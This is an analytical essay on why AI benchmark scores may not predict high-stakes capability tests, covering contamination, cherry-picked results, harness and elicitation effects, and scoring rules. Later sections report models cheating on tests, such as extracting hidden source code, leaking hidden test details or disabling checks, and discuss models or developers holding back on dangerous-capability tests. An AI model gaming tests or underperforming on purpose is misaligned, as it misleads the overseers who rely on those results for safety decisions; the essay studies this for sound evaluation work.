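| The developer published its luckiest run | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| The developer left out its weaker benchmarks | Still high | Still high | Lower |
| The new questions are harder | Still high | Lower for all models | No clear pattern |

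A held-out test that closely imitates the public one can detect contamination but not training to the test task, because practice on the format raises scores on both tests. Practice and leaving out benchmarks with weak results produce the same pattern in the table. Giving the models equal practice before testing can distinguish the two explanations, because it should shrink the gap only if practice caused it.

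Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, changed scores drastically. A lower score on reworded questions may therefore mean that the model's ability depends on the wording, even if it was not trained on the originals.

### A matched test of school mathematics

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, an early test matched to GSM8K, the public set of school mathematics problems. Human writers, working without help from any language model, each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. The researchers then discarded some problems so that the answers were also similar in size to those in GSM8K, which left 1,205 problems.

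People could hardly tell GSM1k, the new test, from GSM8K. In sets of five problems, 19 people picked out the one GSM1k problem 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k was if anything slightly easier. Two models trained before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both tests, although models that old probably solve too few such problems for a difference to show.

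Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it, while the leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no gap. Chance can explain small gaps, since the difference between two tests of this length varies by about 3 points either way for a model that scores 80 per cent. But chance would not lower the scores of nearly every model in a family.

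A small gap does not prove that a leading model never saw the questions. Suppose a model can solve a share *p* of the problems by itself and has memorised the answers to a random share *m*. Memorised answers help only with problems it could not otherwise solve, so

*public score = p + m(1 − p)*

and the gap is *m*(1 − *p*). If the model has memorised 30 per cent of the answers, the gap is 15 points when *p* is 50 per cent but only 1.5 points when *p* is 95 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect something similar happened with Mistral Large, the only Mistral model without a gap. They think it unlikely that its developer kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone, and more likely that strong models learn enough mathematics to solve new problems anyway.

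The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K questions, since models usually assign a higher probability to text they were trained on. This probability had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the gap, which suggests that contamination was part of the cause. But one of the models with the largest gaps assigned the questions a fairly low probability, and the researchers think it may have learned GSM8K's reasoning indirectly, through artificial training data. A family of models that had a few GSM8K questions in its training data showed almost no gap. Finding test questions in the training data is therefore not enough to predict how much they inflated the score.

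Even the models with large gaps had learned some mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new test than on the public one, but it still solved more than half the new problems. Its public score overstated its ability but did provide some evidence of it.

Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025. Once a test's questions are public, it can no longer serve as a held-out test for newer models.

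### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024, after engineers had checked them for faults. The model receives a bug report and the unrepaired code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before February 2026, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test.

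OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too strict and rejected correct solutions. One problem's tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix with another name failed.
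- In 18.8 per cent, the tests also checked for features that the description had not asked for.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

These percentages amount to about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 83.6 per cent, so the best score was already close to the limit. If a developer had used SWE-bench Verified as a screen and given deeper assessment only to models that scored at least 85 per cent, even that model would not have received it. Faulty problems can therefore hide a model's ability by lowering its score.

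The audit could not show whether other faults raised scores, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed. It would have missed any problems whose tests accept an incomplete fix.

OpenAI also checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they remembered. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. Because GPT-5 had the solutions, a separate check confirmed in the strongest cases that it had not revealed too much. The results show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many, or how far their scores would fall on a matched test.

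The faults and the contamination make each other worse. If a hidden test requires a name or feature that the description omits, a model that has seen the original fix has an advantage over one that must rely on programming skill alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included, from memory, the software version that introduced the required feature. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. They may also help explain why Ho and colleagues found SWE-bench Verified such a poor predictor of time horizons.

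OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks in which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It retracted that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro is broken.

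Some of these faults lower scores, as in SWE-bench Verified, but lenient tests, which check too little, raise them. Models seem to have benefited from more than lenient tests. The best model scored 80.3 per cent, which means it passed about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers listed lenient tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks. The model therefore passed at least 36 tasks whose main fault was something else, or at least 26 by the agents' count. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered the original fixes.

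The audits matter beyond routine testing because OpenAI uses coding results in deployment and safety decisions. A faulty benchmark can therefore distort a high-stakes evaluation itself as well as predictions of its result.

### Developers' figures and government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, has compared developers' claims with its own results. In spring 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with publicly available weights. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's nine benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's overall ratings imply that Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

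CAISI's suite included two held-out tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent, although they were only 5 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with mostly secret questions, DeepSeek scored 46 per cent and Opus scored 63 per cent.

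DeepSeek's figures may have been accurate. CAISI reproduced its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the model also lagged on a public set of cyber exercises that DeepSeek had not reported. This suggests that the choice of benchmarks explains at least part of the gap. Contamination or narrow training could also have contributed, since a model trained for a public test will still do well when an outsider repeats it.

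CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The choice may still favour some models, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench to check. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It also notes that the gap between American and Chinese models is steady on the Artificial Analysis index but growing on CAISI's. But that disagreement is about the trend over time and does not explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on the benchmarks its developer reported.

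CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives both a public and a held-out software score for five models:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held-out) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 | 29.8 |

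Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found the model significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

The last column does not measure inflation, because repairing a Python project and translating a whole program require partly different skills, and PortBench may be harder, especially for weaker models. But a difference in difficulty alone should not have reversed the order of the models. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and trailed it by 17 on the held-out one, and both differences are well beyond the margins of error that CAISI gives. Opus 4.8 may have had more exposure to SWE-bench or more practice at similar repairs, or it may be better at repairing software than at translating it. CAISI kept the harness the same, and it may also have suited one model better.

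Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview both scored above 83.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, the estimated maximum score for a model that fails every faulty problem. This could be a sign of contamination, but the comparison is only approximate because CAISI used 489 of the 500 problems, and its description of the scoring suggests that a partly successful fix might have earned some credit.

Z.ai published no cyber results. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be similar to a model from February 2026 in cyber ability and to one from December 2025 overall. Z.ai's coding claims were too favourable, but a forecast of its model's cyber ability based on CAISI's overall rating might have been slightly too low.

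### Publishing only the best score

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, which rates models by users' votes, let some developers test models privately without publishing every version's rating. It identified 27 versions that Meta tested this way in the month before it released its Llama 4 models.

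To see how much a developer could gain, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Each copy's rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference between the copies could easily be due to chance. With that much noise, the highest of 27 ratings would be about 20 points too high on average, even if all 27 versions were identical. Larger gains would require real differences between the versions. Singh and colleagues simulated versions that do differ, but their paper gives inconsistent results: a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

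Developers can train their models for Chatbot Arena even though its users write new prompts every day, because they can collect the prompts that users send to their models, and future prompts will be similar. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of material but varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The benefit for other tasks was limited. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper on tests with hidden components, also identifies the risk that models overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

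Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, work at Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena. This is a reason to be cautious about their criticism of the site's organisers, but it has little bearing on the experiment with identical copies.

### Why secrecy can help, and why it wears off

If developers can practise for new questions of a familiar kind, an evaluator may also need to hide which kinds of task will appear. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, study this with a mathematical game between an evaluator, who has only some of the tasks that matter to the public, and a developer who wants a high score. The game has three stages:

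1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and score the model.
2. The developer decides what kind of model to build.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score.

The public's benefit from a model *θ* is

*u(θ) = Σ μ(f) · f(θ)*

where *f(θ)* is the model's score on task *f* and *μ(f)* is how much that task matters.

If the evaluator announces a fixed test of mathematics and coding, the developer gains nothing from making the model better at recognising medical emergencies. Changing the scoring rule does not help, because the score contains no information about medicine. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any fixed published test that omits some tasks, there are cases where the model with the best score is not the best for the public. This is a worst-case result, and if general capability accounts for most of the differences between models, training for the listed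 tasks will often also improve the omitted ones, and the loss to the public will be smaller.

If the evaluator secretly draws one task at random, the developer has to consider every task it thinks might appear, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The developer therefore has a reason to improve the model's medical ability even if the evaluator has no medical test, as long as the developer thinks one might appear. The public's loss is at most 4*B* times the distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' true importance, where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task. The distance is 0 if the beliefs match the tasks' importance exactly and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

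A single task gives a very noisy score, so the evaluator will want to use more. If it draws *k* tasks, the variance of the average score is about *σ²*/*k*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the model's scores across tasks. But the developer learns which tasks appeared, and over repeated rounds it discovers what the evaluator tends to ask. In a world with *N* tasks, the public's loss after *t* rounds is at most

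*4B · kt / (kt + N)*

even if the developer's beliefs were perfect at the start.

If there are 400 tasks and scores across them have a standard deviation of 30 points, a score based on one task per round also has a standard deviation of 30 points. After ten rounds, the fraction in the formula is 10/410, or 2.4 per cent. Using 16 tasks per round cuts the standard deviation to about 7.5 points but raises the fraction after ten rounds to 160/560, or 29 per cent, which makes the limit on the loss about twelve times as high.

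The public's loss can never exceed *B*, so this limit guarantees nothing once *kt* reaches a third of *N*. With 400 tasks in total and 16 per round, that happens in the ninth round. The real loss may be much smaller than the limit. In a simulation by Truong and colleagues with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a public knowledge test, the loss stayed below 0.01 over 200 rounds.

Truong and colleagues propose to keep adding the kinds of task that the evaluator has neglected. New questions of the kinds already covered are not enough, which fits the result with Chatbot Arena prompts. But adding tasks can be slow. HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. They also acknowledge that secret tests are harder for outsiders to audit.

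The game assumes that the developer wants a high score, but a developer facing a dangerous-capability test may want a low one. If the test is public, it could weaken its model only on the listed tasks and leave similar dangerous abilities intact, whereas a secret test would require it to weaken everything it thought might appear. Truong and colleagues do not analyse this case, but it suggests that secrecy could be useful there too, provided the model has lost the ability rather than hidden it.

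### When a gap changes the ranking

Inflated scores can still rank models correctly. If every model has memorised the same share *m* of the answers, a model that would otherwise score *p* gets *p* + *m*(1 − *p*) on the public test. The models stay in the same order, but the differences between them shrink. With *m* at 30 per cent, a true lead of 10 points becomes 7. A developer that has fitted a forecast to such scores can keep using it for new models as long as *m* does not change.

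The ranking can change when some models have memorised more than others. A model that can solve 60 per cent of the problems and has memorised none scores 60. One that can solve 50 per cent and has memorised 30 per cent of the answers scores 65 if half of those answers are to problems it cannot solve. A lead on a public test is false if the leading model's score is inflated more than the other's and the difference in inflation is larger than the lead. Since the gaps between GSM8K and GSM1k scores ranged from about zero to 8 points, a lead of 5 points on GSM8K between models from different developers was weak evidence of greater ability. Faulty test items can also distort a ranking, especially when only some models can pass them.

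Public and non-public tests can also rank models in the same order. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model tested in July 2026, scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. That was above GLM-5.2, at 24 per cent, and well below the leading American models. The order was the same on AISI's non-public test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, where Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5.

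The public benchmark was less useful for predicting whether Kimi K3 could finish the whole attack. The model completed the simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts, although it never reached the most serious level on ExploitBench, which is running arbitrary code on the target. The leading models reached that level in about half of the 41 tasks. The simulated network had a route deliberately built into it, so completing the attack did not necessarily require the skill that ExploitBench measures at its highest level.

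## How the tester's setup changes the result

Two testers can give the same questions to the same model and get very different scores, because the score also depends on what each tester tells the model, which tools they provide and how long they let it work. Premise 3 (comparable setup) holds only if these choices are comparable in the routine test and the high-stakes one. Testers have more control over this premise than over the others, but it often fails.

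### The parts of a setup

Elicitation involves at least seven choices:

- the prompt, which explains the task and may tell the model to check its work
- the tools, such as a command line or a web browser
- the harness, which passes results back to the model and determines what stays in its memory
- the number of attempts, and whether the best or the average one counts
- the token budget, which limits how long the model can reason and act
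- any fine-tuning on the ability in question
- whether the model's refusals and safeguards are on or off

The number of attempts can make a large difference by itself. If a model succeeds with probability *p* at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

A model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. When Google DeepMind recalculated a model's score on a test of AI research to allow for several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. A score that allows for several attempts is more relevant when a user can easily recognise success. A hacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't, but someone following a model's laboratory instructions may need weeks to discover that the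 instructions were wrong.

Safeguards can lower a dangerous-capability score without affecting a routine one. In 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. The two should do about equally well in mathematics. But a tester who had only Fable 5 might get a low cybersecurity score and wrongly conclude that the model's general ability hardly carried over to that field.

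### Why a score is a lower bound

A failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with the tester's setup, so a score is a lower bound on ability. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the measured score and the score the best feasible setup would have produced.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares harnesses on a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, notes that METR treats its time horizons as lower bounds for this reason. METR spent two to three weeks of engineers' time tuning harnesses for two of its models and put less effort into the rest. Uneven effort can also change a ranking. Suppose one model could score 60 and another 55, but poor elicitation lowers the first score by 15 points and the second by only 5. The measured scores are then 45 and 50, so the weaker model appears to lead.

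The elicitation gap can also grow after a test, as people build better harnesses. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built harnesses for a weaker one. The best harness raised the weaker model's score on tasks about other people's beliefs from 0.489 to 0.912, close to the 0.939 it reached with a harness based on human ideas. The builders used a median of five trial evaluations, and the harnesses worked almost as well on the full set of tasks as on the small sample used to develop them.

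This was the best result from 72 runs, so the typical gain was presumably smaller. Harnesses also helped most where the model's errors were correctable, and errors in a difficult cyberattack may not be. But the experiment shows how a released model could become more capable without a change to its weights, once a stronger model arrives that can build a better harness for it.

### One model, two harnesses

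ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction, which condenses long conversations.

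| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra's best score was 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter and 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000 and the lower-scoring one about $26,000, so a larger budget does not explain the difference. Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter. A tester who studied this effect with only one harness would therefore have badly misjudged it with the other.

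OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at each move, with a shrinking record of what it had tried. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its explanation.

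These results suggest that testers can't convert scores from one harness to another with a fixed correction. The two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points, multiplying it by 2.9. Multiplying Astra's 62.7 per cent by 2.9 gives 181 per cent, which is impossible, and adding 25 points gives 87.7 per cent, which is 12 points too low. The two comparisons did not use the same games, so an exact match was unlikely, but an error of 12 points is large for a forecast near a threshold.

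TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that some news coverage, including TNW's own, ignored the change of harness. It compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, still a very large improvement. But anyone who extended a trend through the mismatched scores would have counted 37 points that came from the harness as progress in the model.

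ARC Prize now reports both figures because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter figure is usually more relevant for forecasting misuse through the developer's own product, because the attacker would have those features too.

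Using the same harness for every model can still produce an unfair ranking, because a model trained to rely on stored reasoning loses more than others when the harness discards it. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with its harness, compared with 30.16 per cent in the official result. If the claim is right, the gap of more than 30 points between Opus 5 and Astra in the Standard harness disappears when each model has a good harness, and the benchmark is saturated.

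### When the developer's own test is the weak one

In an older case, Anthropic tested two models on a subset of RE-Bench, an AI research test where a score of 1 is expert level. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 0.21 and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.24. METR had previously obtained 0.51 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet on the same subset, so the two testers' scores for the same model differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models.

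Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so elicitation may not account for the whole gap. Even so, the case shows how a poor setup could mislead someone checking a forecast. If a routine benchmark had predicted a score of 0.5, the forecast would have looked far too high compared with Anthropic's result but almost exactly right compared with METR's.

Meta's tests also understated its models' cyber abilities. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, performance on one set of tests rose from 5 to 100 per cent. The model was not dangerous, but Meta's low scores did not justify that conclusion.

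These cases illustrate a broader criticism of the evaluation reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in 2025. Critics said the companies sometimes withheld important tools, allowed only one attempt, or counted a failure when the model gave up early or put its answer in the wrong format, all problems that real users can fix. They also said the companies rarely explained why strong results were compatible with safety. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI placed the model below its High threshold without saying what result would have put it above.

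The criticism relied on selected examples because the companies published too little for a systematic comparison. These examples show that large elicitation gaps have occurred, but not how large the gaps usually are. The companies can also argue, in partial defence, that weak elicitation matters less when a model is far below a threshold. With gaps as large as those for Astra and on RE-Bench, however, a model would have to be well below the threshold for that defence to hold.

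By 2026, outside testers had more information and tools. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness. The guide directly addresses the problem of unfamiliar setups. OpenAI had also answered an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, which, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites testing by METR.

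Anthropic also now puts less emphasis on results that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Any one score from poor elicitation therefore matters less, but forecasters have a less definite outcome to predict.

Readers outside the companies still cannot check much of this. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers advance faster.

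### Scoring a model that cheats

The rules for counting successes can matter even more than the harness. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had previously tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

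METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As success | Over 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate of the model's horizon, 11.3 hours, would put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest estimate, 270 hours, is almost seven working weeks and about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

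Each rule depends on a different assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Suppose it solves three long tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Counting the four as failures gives a success rate of 30 per cent and assumes the model would have solved none of them honestly. Counting them as successes gives 70 per cent and assumes it would have solved them all. Leaving them out gives 50 per cent and assumes it would have done as well on them as on the other six. In METR's data, leaving out the cheating also removed every result for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that method's interval is so wide.

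METR considers none of the three figures robust. To judge whether the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, it relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and had not reached the threshold. METR therefore used a forecast from routine results in place of the test that the forecast was supposed to predict. That may be reasonable when a model is well below a threshold, but METR had no reliable result to check the forecast against, and OpenAI, which supplied the scores, had an interest in the conclusion.

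Models also cheat in cyber tests. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, define cheating more broadly than METR does. They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester has implemented it, even if it breaks no stated rule. The model may find the solution somewhere it shouldn't be available, or satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the task.

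A search of CAISI's past test records found successes due to cheating on three benchmarks. On an internal benchmark about exploiting known software flaws, at least 4.8 per cent of the records contained such a success, in which the model crashed the target server by flooding it instead of using the intended flaw. The figure was 0.3 per cent on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, models cheated by looking up later versions of the code in 0.1 per cent of records and by disabling checks in 0.2 per cent.

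Most of these rates are too small to matter for a forecast, but they are minimums and are averaged over several models. On Cybench, NIST found that GPT-5 had used an answer from the internet in three cases and o3 in one, but found no cases for any other model. NIST also describes a study with "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, which a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Unnoticed cheating may therefore inflate the strongest models' scores most, and it puts models that keep to the intended task at a disadvantage.

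Routine and high-stakes tests are likely to treat cheating differently. Engineers who run a benchmark every week will probably accept the automatic score, which can count cheating as success, whereas an outside assessor may read the records of each attempt and mark cheating as failure. Someone comparing the scores might conclude that the model's ability had not transferred to the high-stakes test, when only the scoring rule had changed.

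NIST recommends that testers review the records, using AI tools to help them search. CAISI also recommends that testers close loopholes, state the rules clearly in the prompt and standardise what models may use. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats.

Testers can also have people score a model's work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has added more open-ended tasks to its tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. A model can't pass such a task by tampering with an automatic scorer, but human scoring is slower and depends more on the scorer's judgement.

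### Fixing failures before counting them

METR's guidelines for elicitation offer a way to reduce the gap without trying every possible setup. The testers divide their tasks into a development set, which they use to improve the setup, and a test set, which they use for the final score. They then proceed as follows:

1. They give the model the best tools and harness available, along with basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools.
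2. They run the development tasks, find out why the model fails, and fix the most important causes.
3. They run the test tasks. If a failure has nothing to do with ability, they fix it and repeat the task, or simply count the attempt as a success. Most other failures stand.

METR calls a failure "spurious" if a small change would fix it on almost any task, such as a refusal, a crash, or a bug that cuts off the instructions. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept. A "tradeoff" failure is easy to fix on one kind of task, but the same fix may do harm on another. For instance, a model may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks. Testers can correct tradeoffs during the final test, or work on them beforehand and accept the failures that remain.

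Suppose a model solves 8 of 20 test tasks, refuses 3, crashes on 1 and fails the other 8 for lack of ability. Its raw score is 40 per cent. Counting the four spurious failures (the refusals and the crash) as successes raises the score to 60 per cent, so the model would cross a 50 per cent threshold only after this correction.

The separate test set prevents testers from fitting the harness to the tasks they will score, which would inflate the result. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test set is a sign that the fixes don't carry over. METR also says that testers' discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat should not reduce the total score, and treats a significant reduction as evidence of manipulation. This rule suits a dangerous-capability test, where the developer may prefer a low score. For a benchmark on a product page, changes that raise the score would be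 suspicious.

METR described the guidelines as informed guesses. When it published them, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation using them or confirmed that the types of failure are really distinct. METR classes it as a spurious failure when a model gives up with plenty of tokens left, but as a tradeoff when a model abandons a particular approach too easily. These cases can be hard to tell apart, so two careful teams could score the same record differently.

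### When a low score can rule out a danger

OpenAI's frameworks treat some poor results as evidence that a model is below a threshold. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out conditions under which a developer could defend that conclusion. The developer chooses a task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it, gets the model to perform as well as it can, and uses the result to estimate an upper limit on the actual danger.

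To account for human attackers, the developer has testers play their part. If the testers are more capable than the attackers and still fail, the attackers should fail too. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. On this view, judging elicitation mostly means comparing the testers' labour and skill with the attackers'.

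For such a limit to hold, several things have to be true:

- The testers must be at least as capable as the people they represent.
- The model and the conditions of its use must stay the same, or the developer must repeat the test as harnesses and training methods improve.
- The model's weights must be secure. Once they are public, no team can stand in for everyone who might work on them.
- The model must not be holding back, or the developer must have a way to overcome this, such as fine-tuning.
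- The margin below the threshold must cover the remaining errors.

Fine-tuning does not guarantee a model's best performance. If testers train it to imitate human solutions, it may not learn the method that suits it best. The AI systems tested on RE-Bench, for instance, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training them to work as people do could have made them perform worse.

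Developers have begun to promise to consider attackers' resources when testing their models. Stelling and colleagues quote a framework in which the developer bases its elicitation effort on the resources available to the relevant threat actors, using methods such as fine-tuning, better prompts and additional tools. They gave the framework 75 per cent on this criterion, partly because the developer did not explain what resources it assumed those actors had.

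The margin between a model's score and a threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of how many points better elicitation would add. Suppose a model scores 20 per cent on a cyber test and the threshold is 40 per cent. The developer can claim that the model is below the threshold if better elicitation would add less than 20 points. The Provider Adapter added 37 points to Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3, so the developer would need evidence that a similar gain is not possible on its cyber test.

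### Checking the testers on a general benchmark

Nobody knows the right score for a new model on a dangerous-capability test, so it is hard to tell from the result whether the testers did a good job. One proposal is to check the testers on general benchmarks, where their scores can be compared with other teams'. METR's guidelines contain two forms of this idea. A team with several versions of a model or harness may choose those that did best on a relevant benchmark, and it should also try its whole procedure on an older reference model to check that the score is about as expected.

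Such a check can expose a bad setup with little effort. Anyone who compared Anthropic's 0.21 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet with METR's 0.51 would have had reason to examine Anthropic's elicitation before relying on its result for the next model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* also provides some evidence that skill in building harnesses matters in general. The quality of the model that built the harness mattered more than how many trial evaluations it ran, although all the tasks were similar.

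A good score on the check is less informative, because skill with one setup may not carry over to another. By METR's definition, the fix for a spurious failure works almost everywhere, so a general benchmark should reveal most bugs and formatting errors. But the fix for a tradeoff may not transfer to other tasks. For example, a harness that condenses long conversations might work well for puzzle games but fail in a cyberattack if it drops a password the model needs 50 steps later.

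General benchmarks also contain few requests that a model would refuse, so a team could match the best published scores in mathematics and coding and then run the cyber test with refusals still switched on. If the team checks its harness with an older reference model, that model may do as well as expected even though the harness discards private reasoning, and the team would not discover that newer models depend on that reasoning. If regulators or customers began to rely on the check, teams could also tune their harnesses for the benchmark it uses, as developers already train models for popular benchmarks.

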